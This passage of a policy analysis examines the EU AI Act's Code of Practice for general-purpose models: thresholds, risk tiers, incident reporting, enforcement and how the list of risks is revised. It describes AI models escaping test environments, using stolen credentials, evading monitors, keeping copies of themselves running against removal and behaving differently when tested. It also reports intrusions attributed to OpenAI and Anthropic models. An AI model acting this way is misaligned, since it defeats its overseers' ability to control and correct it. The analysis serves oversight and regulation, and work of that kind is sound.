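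His strongest point is that an open definition gives providers room to decide what counts, although the Code's four specified risks limit that room. His argument about the past is weaker than it sounds, because even good forecasts use past data. The important question is how soon someone notices that the threshold no longer fits. He also goes too far in writing that the threshold "provides no certainty". A provider can use it to determine fairly exactly whether it must start examining risks, though not which risks to examine. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the law does not treat all such models as harmless.

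### A crude number that companies can contest

Hacker and colleagues object more to the definition behind the number than to the number itself. The definition ties systemic risk to the "most advanced" models, so a model can stop qualifying when rivals overtake it. When progress slows and many models perform about equally well, nobody can say which are the most advanced. By contrast, a large platform's status under the Digital Services Act depends on its own user numbers, not on how it compares with newer rivals.

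The compute presumption makes this odder, because its threshold doesn't rise as models advance unless the Commission changes it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. GPT-4 is far from the most advanced models of 2026, so it no longer fits the definition of high-impact capabilities, yet its training compute remains above the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A provider in this position would have to use the rebuttal procedure to argue that its model is out of date.

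If legislators separated the definition of systemic risk from the decision about which models to cover, as Hacker and colleagues want, they could select models by computation, test scores, release date or company size. A threshold would still be crude, but legislators would no longer have to claim that it separates dangerous models from safe ones.

In its guidelines, the Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Relying on these estimates also saves the evaluation unit considerable time. Suppose 200 models are above the threshold and each of the unit's 36 staff works 220 days a year, for a total of 7,920 days. Testing every model for 20 days, the time the Code suggests for evaluating a single risk, would take 4,000 days, about half the unit's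 capacity. If providers instead estimate the computation and 150 of them contest the result, the unit would spend 750 days at five days per case, less than a tenth of its capacity.

This works only if the Commission answers quickly. Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify but sets no deadline for the reply, so a small company could spend months preparing for duties it turns out not to have. The Code's chairs asked for a "rapid and reliable mechanism" for this reason. A fixed deadline of a month or two would make the threshold fairer with little downside.

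Rebuttal also corrects errors in only one direction, because companies have good reason to contest the coverage of a harmless model above the threshold but not to report a dangerous one below it. The scientific panel and the AI Office have to find those dangerous models themselves, and the example of ESM3 suggests that they should look first at models that do not use human language.

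## Turning a listed risk into duties that can be checked

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice adds detail to these few lines by breaking the work on each risk into documents, tests and decisions that the AI Office can inspect. Some of these steps yield measurements and others depend on guesses, and the steps that depend on guesses are quite different for loss of control than for discrimination.

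### From a scenario to a decision

A signatory must take a model through a full assessment before placing it on the market. Once the signatory has identified a systemic risk, Samwald and colleagues require it to do the following:

1. Write scenarios that describe how the risk could lead to harm.
2. Gather background information and test the model with state-of-the-art methods. The tests must include open-ended exploration, and testers must get at least as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could.
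3. Model the risk by tracing the pathways from the model to the harm.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
5. Define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
6. Add a safety margin.
7. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, the signatory must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

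The framework needs a tier that has not yet been reached because a company could otherwise define a single tier, reach it and have nothing further to watch for.

The safety margin has to allow for weak tests, safeguards that fail, and capabilities that improve after the assessment. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes 50% of the tasks in a hacking test. Suppose also that better tools raised the scores of the company's earlier models by up to 12 points after release, and that repeated runs of the test differ by about 3 points. A cautious company would subtract both and treat the tier as reached at 35%. The Code contains no formula, so a rival could choose 45% and still claim to have a margin. But the Code mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which gives the AI Office grounds to demand a wider margin from a company that has underestimated its models before.

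The Code is stricter about the four specified risks in two ways. A signatory cannot argue that they are not systemic, and it must define tiers for them. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The first difference matters more, because the remaining steps are the same for all systemic risks, but a signatory that concludes that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model skips all seven steps.

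The AI Office receives the results in a Model Report, normally by the day of release. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can see what the scores mean. Providers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

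Someone in the company must also be accountable for these duties. The Code presumes that responsibilities are clear if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that, of the Code's rules on responsibility, this part needed the most clarification, and gives providers a checklist.

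### Two risks through the same steps

The table takes one scenario for each risk through the procedure. It assumes that the provider has accepted discrimination as a systemic risk.

| Step | Loss of control | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A coding agent leaves its test environment, rents servers with stolen passwords and keeps running after staff cut off its access | Many employers use screening software built on one model, which ranks women below equally qualified men |
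| What tests can measure | How often the agent gets out, and how often monitors notice | The difference in ranking between applications that differ only in the name |
| What the provider must guess | Whether the model behaves the same outside tests, and whether people could stop it | How many applications the model handles, and how often recruiters follow it |
| Estimate | Very uncertain probability, possibly extreme severity | Some harm almost certain, with severity depending on use |
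| Criterion | Capability tiers | A limit on the difference |
| Margin | For hidden abilities and better tools after release | For untested languages, jobs and groups |
| If the risk is unacceptable | Stop using the model, even inside the company | Bar its use in hiring until the difference is small enough |

Even the measurable part of loss of control can be tested only within limits. Suppose an agent makes no attempt to escape in 300 test runs. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attempts (0.99^300), so the provider can only say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1%. If its customers start 100,000 agent sessions a day, it has not ruled out nearly 1,000 escape attempts a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without an attempt. These calculations hold only if the model behaves in tests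 as it does elsewhere, and a model that recognises tests may not.

A provider can still write tiers that a tester could apply. One possible set is:

| Tier | Test result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model never leaves a standard test environment | Routine monitoring |
| 2 | It sometimes gets out, but monitors notice promptly | Stronger isolation and no internet access during tests |
| 3 | It gets out and monitors miss it | Human approval before any agent can reach outside systems |
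| 4 | It keeps copies of itself running while testers try to remove them | No use of the model, inside or outside the company |

The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion would probably belong in the third tier, because it reached outside systems and OpenAI noticed late. A provider can use a closed network to test whether a system belongs in the fourth tier, but not to test what that system would do afterwards in the world, so the estimate of severity would still be a guess even with good tiers.

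Testing for discrimination is much easier and requires no volunteers, laboratory or dangerous materials. Suppose a provider gives a model 10,000 job applications with men's names and the same 10,000 with women's names. The model shortlists 50% of the men and 48% of the women. If the provider treats the two sets as separate samples, the difference has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Comparing the two versions of each application would usually narrow that margin further.

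The provider may have to guess how many people this affects. If products built on the model handle a million applications from women each year, a two-point gap means 20,000 fewer women on shortlists, compared with 2,000 if they handle 100,000. The employers and software companies have these application numbers, but the provider may not. The Code encourages cooperation with them, so a provider could ask its largest customers before guessing.

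Discrimination also fits badly into tiers. The Code requires tiers based on capabilities and lets a signatory add propensities, meaning what a model tends to do. Bias is a propensity, and a model can become more biased without becoming more capable. A provider would therefore need another criterion, such as a maximum gap of one percentage point, which would still affect 10,000 women at a million applications a year. Nothing in the Code supports that limit, and EU equality law sets no permitted gap.

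Discrimination is thus difficult to test mostly because it involves value judgments and data on use is missing, whereas loss of control involves events that nobody can safely reproduce. An observed harm is easier to test. There is no technical reason to exempt it from the procedure, so the case for leaving discrimination in the second tier has to rest on the legal definition.

The Digital Services Act may fill part of the gap for ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine under that act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who considers the act the main framework for ChatGPT's risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors. She also points out that the act does not regulate how companies build or train models. ChatGPT's designation would therefore not cover an employer's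 screening software that uses the same model.

### What the companies' own frameworks covered

The Code's mandatory list overlaps only partly with the 2025 versions of large AI companies' safety frameworks. Companies had published such frameworks before the Code applied, and critics said the list copied them. The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

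| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical to nuclear | Thresholds for biological and chemical risks; nuclear and radiological risks only under study | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| Cyber offence | Thresholds | Under study, without a formal threshold | Thresholds |
| Loss of control | Mainly through thresholds for AI that improves itself | Mainly through thresholds for automated AI research | Thresholds for automated AI research, and an early approach to models that might undermine human control |
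| Harmful manipulation | Dropped as a tracked category | No threshold | Threshold |
| Discrimination | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

All three companies had thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI development. The Code called for manipulation tiers that two of the three did not have. That counts against the claim that the drafters only wrote down existing practice, although the last row shows why civil society groups suspected this.

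The frameworks also treated loss of control indirectly. A threshold for automated AI research depends on whether a model can speed up the development of its successors, while the concern in the Code is whether people can still direct, modify or shut down the model. A model could be poor at research and still escape from a badly built test environment. In late July 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code.

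### Reporting what goes wrong

If a model's involvement leads to serious harm, directly or indirectly, a signatory has to send the AI Office an initial report within a fixed time:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

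A signatory must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

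Near misses have no separate reporting deadline. A signatory must consider them when it identifies risks, and may have to update its Model Report after one. But the AI Office may learn only months later of an escape that staff stopped in time. A short notice within, say, 15 days would take little effort and give the AI Office far more data on loss of control than reports of serious incidents alone.

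Discrimination is on the list of reportable harms, but the provider will seldom hear of it, because rejected applicants do not know which model ranked them. A low number of reports would therefore be poor evidence of how common discrimination is.

### Who gets relief from these duties

The Code's principle of proportionality limits the burden on signatories. The depth of an assessment and the detail of a report should match the risk, and signatories need not repeat earlier work that still applies. For example, a company that releases a slightly changed model can reuse most of its scenarios.

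Small and medium-sized firms, and "small mid-caps" (companies with fewer than 750 employees), may write less detailed Model Reports. They can assign oversight of systemic risk to one board member instead of a committee. They still have to carry out the evaluations, though the AI Office may help them with outside ones.

The largest saving comes from the rule on "similarly safe or safer" models. A signatory compares its new model with a reference model and has to show, for a given risk, that:

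- it foresees no materially different scenario
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not matter for the risk
- no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk

If the new model passes for a given risk, the signatory does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every identified risk, the signatory also does not need to make the six-monthly updates. A company might use this rule for a smaller, cheaper version of its flagship model. A new flagship could pass for manipulation but fail for cyber offence.

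The rule is weak in which reference models it allows. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment itself, which prevents a long series of small increases from adding up unnoticed. But any model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also be used, as long as its provider understands it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Some of these models never went through anything like the Code's procedure.

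The rule also favours established companies. A signatory needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. The Code assumes a signatory has this knowledge if the model is its own or if it has all the information a full assessment would require, including the parameters. OpenAI can therefore compare a new model with its own older ones, but a newcomer usually cannot use OpenAI's models in this way, even if its first model is clearly weaker. The AI Office could correct this by assessing a few openly available models and publishing them as references for everyone.

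### Industry's objection and the answer to it

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Hugging Face objected more specifically that small developers lack the staff for procedures that large companies can handle.

If five people spend the 20 business days that the Code suggests on each of the four specified risks, the total is 400 person-days, or almost two years of work for one person. At an illustrative rate of €1,000 a day, that costs €400,000, before computing, outside evaluators and security. This equals 0.004% of revenue for a company that takes in €10 billion and 2% for one that takes in €20 million. Much of the work will have to be repeated for the next flagship model.

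A company that can afford to train a model in the systemic-risk tier can probably afford to evaluate it too. A modern AI chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so reaching the tier's threshold of 10^25 operations takes about seven million chip-hours. At €2 an hour, the training run costs about €14 million, and the evaluations add roughly 3%.

Delay may be a bigger burden than wages. A company that releases a new version every month cannot add 20 business days, or four weeks, to each release. It can shorten the wait by running evaluations in parallel and during the last stage of training. The AI Office may also let a company that acts in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends the main justification straight away. The shortage of specialists is harder to solve. A signatory that cannot find qualified outside evaluators, for example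 after a public call of 20 business days, may proceed without them but must count their absence as an extra uncertainty.

The burden of these duties is easier to defend if they work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. The three that stood out were reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these would be effective in each of four risk areas, including weapons and discrimination.

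The survey records opinions, and nobody has compared outcomes with and without the measures. People who study AI risk may also overrate the tools of their own field. Still, the Code contains all three measures, and each produces information that regulators lack. The objection is stronger against duties that produce only documents, and against full assessments of models well behind the frontier.

### Enforcement since August 2026

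The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but it has few people to use this and its other powers. The New York Times counted about 40 people in the AI safety unit in September, while the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100. Eight think tanks want 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), which expects enforcement to follow complaints rather than systematic checks until the team grows.

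The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. Before the requests, its supervision was very cooperative, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

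On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October the press reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's case concerns Hugging Face, and Anthropic's concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies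 monitor the use of their models.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information: how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are useful for a forecast risk because the answers would show whether an incident changed a company's estimate.

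The Commission may lack legal grounds to act, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Signatories to the voluntary code have promised to assess risks during development as well, but the code cannot extend the Act.

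The exemption looks weaker for part of the Hugging Face case. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, and if customers in the EU could already use that model, the test took place after its release. The Commission could also argue that a company's failure to contain a prototype casts doubt on the security of the models it already sells. If courts reject both arguments, the Act will have a serious gap, because loss of control may well begin inside a company.

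Every step reported up to late November was a request for information. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others call on the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results.

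Outside evaluators could supply some of that capacity. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published by its AI Office, covers their qualifications and independence. In January 2027 the AI Office will hold another workshop, this time on "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period with access like its employees'. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves open who would grade these evaluators, what they could see and when a provider could redact their findings. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

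### Signs that a duty is failing

More access will not help the AI Office much if it cannot tell a careful assessment from one that is only well written. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that safety claims depend on findings and also on choices, including what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper argues that providers do not have to disclose these as decisions, and it proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

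She somewhat understates the duties of signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. But the AI Office sees that record only if it asks, and the public gets at most a summary. With a common list of choices, people could also compare companies, which they can't do when each company writes its justification in its own terms.

Several signs would suggest that a provider is going through the motions:

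- The scenarios are copied from one model to the next. Some copying is legitimate, because the Code allows reuse. It is suspicious if the new model can browse the web or run programs and the scenarios still describe a chatbot.
- A tier has no test behind it. "Substantial help to a skilled attacker" means little unless the provider can name the result that would put a model in that tier.
- The estimates never change. If a company rates cyber risk "moderate" for four models in a row while their hacking scores double, the rating probably does not depend on the scores. Better safeguards could explain it, and the company can show this, since the Code requires a comparison of the risk with safeguards and with the model's full abilities drawn out.
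- A tier boundary rises just before a model would have crossed it. The framework's changelog has to explain how and why it changed.
- Incidents leave no trace. After July 2026, any provider of similar agents should have revised its scenarios for loss of control or explained why the intrusion did not affect them.

The AI Office could check most of these signs without running any tests, by comparing two successive reports from the same company. The office has about 40 people, so it would make sense to start with these comparisons and reserve its own evaluations for companies whose reports stay the same when their models change.

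## Revising the list as predictions succeed or fail

Two successive reports from the same company may show that a listed risk is fading or that an unlisted one is growing, but the four specified risks stay the same until someone revises the Code. The longer a revision takes, the more the list must rely on forecasts. If drafters could add a risk within weeks of the first documented harm, they would lose little by naming only observed harms, but if a revision takes years, they have to name risks before the harm occurs.

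Suppose, for illustration, that duties on a risk cost €2 million a month and, once attacks begin, prevent €10 million of damage a month. If the list covers only observed harms, each month between the first attack and the revision has a net cost of €8 million, which comes to €16 million if revision takes two months and €192 million if it takes two years. Listing the risk early costs €2 million for each month before the first attack. Early listing is therefore cheaper if it comes less than eight months before the first attack when revision takes two months, or less than eight years before it when revision takes two years.

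The calculation holds only if the attacks happen. If they never do, the early duties cost €2 million a month until someone removes them. Fast revision is also little use against a single event that kills thousands of people, because the revision would come only after the harm the duty was meant to prevent.

### The EU's tools and their speed

| Tool | What it can change | How long it takes | Position in late 2026 |
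|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office guidance | How providers should interpret existing duties | No fixed procedure | Guidelines since July 2025 |
| Alert from the scientific panel | The treatment of one model | A majority vote, then no fixed deadline | Available since August 2026 |
| Delegated act | The compute threshold, benchmarks and Annex XIII | Drafting, then up to six months for objections | Threshold still 10^25 FLOP |
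| Review of the Code | The four specified risks and the rest of the Code | At least every two years | First review due by July 2027 |
| Amendment of the Act | Anything, including the definition of systemic risk | Eight months for the 2026 omnibus, over three years for the original Act | Used in 2026, but not for systemic risk |

Under Article 51(3), the European Commission must amend the compute threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and under Article 52(4) it may update the criteria in Annex XIII. It makes these changes through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under a power the legislators have given it. As Carey explains, the EU treaties confine delegated acts to the "non-essential elements" of a law. The Commission can therefore change which models are covered, but it cannot use these powers to add a risk.

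The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. Carey expected the Commission to use the power often because training computation grows so fast, but the threshold is still the one in the original Act.

Under the European Union's *Article 90*, the scientific panel may alert the AI Office about a single model if it suspects that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. The panel has 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The European Union's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of them to approve an alert, which is 31 votes if every seat is filled. A "concrete identifiable" risk sounds more demanding than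 a reasonably foreseeable one, and a trend alone might not persuade 31 experts. The panel sends alerts through a secure interface, so outsiders may not learn of them. Every enforcement step reported by late November 2026 was a request for information, so no alert had visibly led to a designation.

Without a new law, only a revision of the Code can change the four specified risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) says the Code will be reviewed at least every two years and may be updated earlier if the technology or the risks change. But signatories must agree to any new text, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time. Adding a fifth specified risk could therefore lead some of them to withdraw. It is also unclear what happens to a company that wants to keep following the old version.

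Guidance is faster. For example, the July 2025 guidelines clarified that a company contesting the presumption of systemic risk must argue from its model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Act mentions only "specific characteristics". Guidance cannot make a risk mandatory, but signatories must consider information from the AI Office when they identify risks, so the office could get all of them to consider a new risk within weeks.

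Companies also revise their own safety frameworks more often than the Code's drafters are required to revise the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a framework assessment at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a near miss that points to a systemic risk. A diligent company could therefore respond to a new danger long before the drafters update the Code.

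Technical standards would probably be the slowest way to revise the list. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and they published the first one almost three and a half years later, in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models by then.

### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change the compute threshold, Annex XIII or the panel's alerts. It restated the rules on delegated acts without changing how the Commission can use them for general-purpose models. Its main change to these tools is that the Commission now judges by itself whether a code of practice is adequate, after taking "utmost account" of the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. Previously the AI Office and the Board made that judgement together.

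The old paragraph also allowed the Commission to give a code general validity throughout the EU. The new one does not, so adding a risk to the Code will still not bind a company that refuses to sign it.

The omnibus is also the best evidence of how fast the EU can amend the Act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) dates the Commission's draft to 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the draft. Legislators were working to a deadline of 2 August, when many of the rules they wanted to postpone would otherwise have begun to apply, so another amendment could easily take longer.

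The omnibus's new ban on systems that make intimate images without consent responds directly to observed harm. In the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the omnibus, legislators justify the ban by pointing to the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems. Legislators can evidently move quickly on a harm that everyone can see, but waiting for that harm leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and many had already become victims before the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

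### What the Code's chairs proposed

The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission to publish an updating mechanism together with the Code. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they suggest a review about every two years, so that companies know when to expect changes. Each review could be less thorough than the nine-month process that produced the first version. Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance, and in "very rare and exceptional cases" an emergency update could take effect immediately.

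The Commission adopted the two-year interval. It has said it may propose a streamlined process for updates, which falls short of an emergency procedure. An immediate update would also conflict with the rule that signatories must agree to new text. To avoid this conflict, companies could agree when they sign to accept emergency updates for a limited period, such as six months. They might agree to this if each update lapsed unless an ordinary review confirmed it.

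The chairs also worried that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development. They proposed a foresight unit, staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI. The AI Office now does some of this work. Uuk reports that in November 2026 it presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing, according to Mätzler. A foresight unit would be most useful if it published dated forecasts, because others could then check them at the next review.

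interface's *From Code to Compliance* also counts updating mechanisms among the things the AI Office must build for the Code to succeed. The chairs' schedule is sensible for wording and procedures, but two years is a long time to wait for a new risk when leading companies release several models a year. The emergency procedure matters more than its place in their statement suggests.

### California's yearly review

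SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review happens twice as often as the EU's review of the Code, but it covers only which models and companies fall under the law. The definitions change only if the legislature acts on the recommendations.

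The EU has roughly the opposite arrangement. The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law, but has no fixed date for doing so. The list of risks has a review date, but changing it requires the companies' consent. The drafters of California's list of catastrophic risks relied on forecasts, and they had more reason to, because that list has no review date and no quick procedure for changing it.

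### How late an observed-only list would have been

Cyber offence is the best test case because it went from forecast to observed harm while the EU was writing its rules. Researchers had warned of AI-run hacking for years before legislators named offensive cyber capabilities in Recital 110 of the Act, dated 13 June 2024. The Code's first draft listed cyber offence that November, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. In November 2025 Anthropic reported the first well-documented campaign in which a model did most of the hacking, about 17 months after the date of the Act and three months after the duties began to apply.

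The table shows when cyber offence would have joined the mandatory list if the drafters had instead listed only observed harms and started revising it as soon as Anthropic published its report. The emergency update is hypothetical and takes two months.

| Route | Cyber offence listed | Delay compared with 2 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency update of the Code | January 2026 | About 5 months |
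| Amendment of the Act, at the speed of the omnibus | July 2026 | Almost 12 months |
| Review of the Code, finished on schedule | July 2027 | 23 months |
| Review of the Code that starts in July 2027 and takes nine months, like the first drafting | April 2028 | 32 months |
| Amendment of the Act, at the speed of the original law | Early 2029 | About 42 months |

If the drafters had waited for a scheduled review, cyber offence would still be missing from the list today, more than a year after Anthropic's report and after AI-assisted attacks on Swiss infrastructure. If an amendment had then passed as quickly as the omnibus, the delay would have mattered much less. Cyber offence would have been added just before the Commission could impose its first fines, and nobody could have enforced the duty during the year it was missing.

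These delays measure how long companies could have left out cyber offence, and they probably overstate the practical loss because some companies would have tested for it anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had thresholds for cyber offence in their own frameworks, and a signatory might have found the risk through its wider search. Criminals had also used models for smaller jobs before November 2025, so a regulator that counted those cases could have started earlier. Listing the risk did not prevent the attacks either.

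Hugging Face, the Code's best-known sceptic, had accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk by March 2025. A strict rule requiring observed harm would have recognised that risk later.

### When to add, promote, demote and remove a risk

The Code has no published criteria for moving a risk between the tiers. The following rules would supply them, using the same grades of evidence as before:

| Change | Trigger |
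|---|---|
| Add to the second tier | A forecast gives a pathway, a date and an indicator, and the harm could meet the Act's definition |
| Promote to the mandatory list | The decisive step happens in a near miss or a realistic test, and the newest models make it clearly more likely than older ones do |
| Demote to the second tier | The forecast date passes, the indicator has not moved, and tests large enough to find an effect have found none |
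| Remove | Evidence refutes the pathway, or two reviews in a row produce nothing in its favour |

The rule for promoting risks to the mandatory list needs an exception for harms that could kill thousands of people at once. For these, drafters should name a warning sign in advance and promote the risk when it appears, without waiting for the decisive step. Biological weapons would stay on the mandatory list under this exception, because models have already outscored expert virologists on a test of practical knowledge. Loss of control would have met the ordinary trigger in July 2026, but if it had been in the second tier, only an emergency update could have promoted it before July 2027.

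Manipulation is the risk most likely to move down the list, because the newest models may not make it clearly more likely than small models with the right training do. Discrimination could move up if researchers showed that prejudice increases with capability in current models.

Skills that only the best models have this year will be in cheap, freely available ones within a year or two. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific" to the most advanced models, so a risk from those skills may then have to leave the list, even though more people than ever can cause the harm. Before removing it, the AI Office should check whether the newest models still make attacks worse and whether other laws can deal with the older ones.

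A better reason for demotion is that society has adapted. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission expects the set of models with systemic risk to change partly because of "potential societal adaptation". For example, if software companies learn to fix flaws as fast as AI finds them, the same hacking skills will do less damage.

Promotion should be faster than demotion, because an unnecessary test harms a company less than a missed catastrophe harms the public. Companies still need time to prepare, however. The Code already gives a signatory six months to adjust when a model it used as a safe reference loses that status. The same period would suit a newly promoted risk, though in an emergency a month might have to be enough.

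### Expiry dates and quiet years

Expiry dates would help keep the list from growing as new risks are added. Every risk that is mandatory because of a forecast would drop to the second tier on a fixed date, perhaps a year after the date in the forecast, unless the AI Office renewed its mandatory status and gave reasons. Sceptics could accept a forecast more easily if they knew when it would lapse.

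The Act does the reverse with the Commission's own powers. The Commission's authority to adopt delegated acts on general-purpose models lasts five years from August 2024, then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal prevents a power from lapsing by accident, which is a real danger in such a small office. The Commission must also report on the delegation nine months before it ends. A similar report before each risk's expiry date would make an accidental lapse less likely, and a risk that did lapse would remain in the second tier.

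The main objection to expiry dates is that an absence of harm may mean the duties worked, and the more effective the duties are, the weaker the evidence from a quiet period. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, in which case it would cause an average of one attack every two years, at random times, if there were no duties. Without duties, two years with no attacks should lower the regulator's belief in the danger to about 27%. If the duties prevent 80% of attacks, the same two years should lower it only to 45%, because there would probably be no attack even if the danger were real.

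The same argument could keep any duty in force forever, including one against an imaginary danger. The AI Office therefore needs evidence that the duties do not affect, or affect much less:

- what the newest models can do with their safeguards removed
- how often people attempt the harm and fail
- what happens with comparable models whose providers do not follow the Code

Companies hold most of the data on failed attempts. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed with signatories how information on real-world use could help assess systemic risks, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Counts of blocked requests would be a useful start, although they depend on how broad each company's filters are.

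For biological weapons, the AI Office could repeat the laboratory trial before each expiry date, using current models without safeguards. If beginners still gained nothing in a trial large enough to detect a doubling of their success rate, the case for keeping the risk mandatory would be much weaker. If they gained a lot but no attack had occurred, safeguards might have prevented one, and the AI Office should renew the duty.
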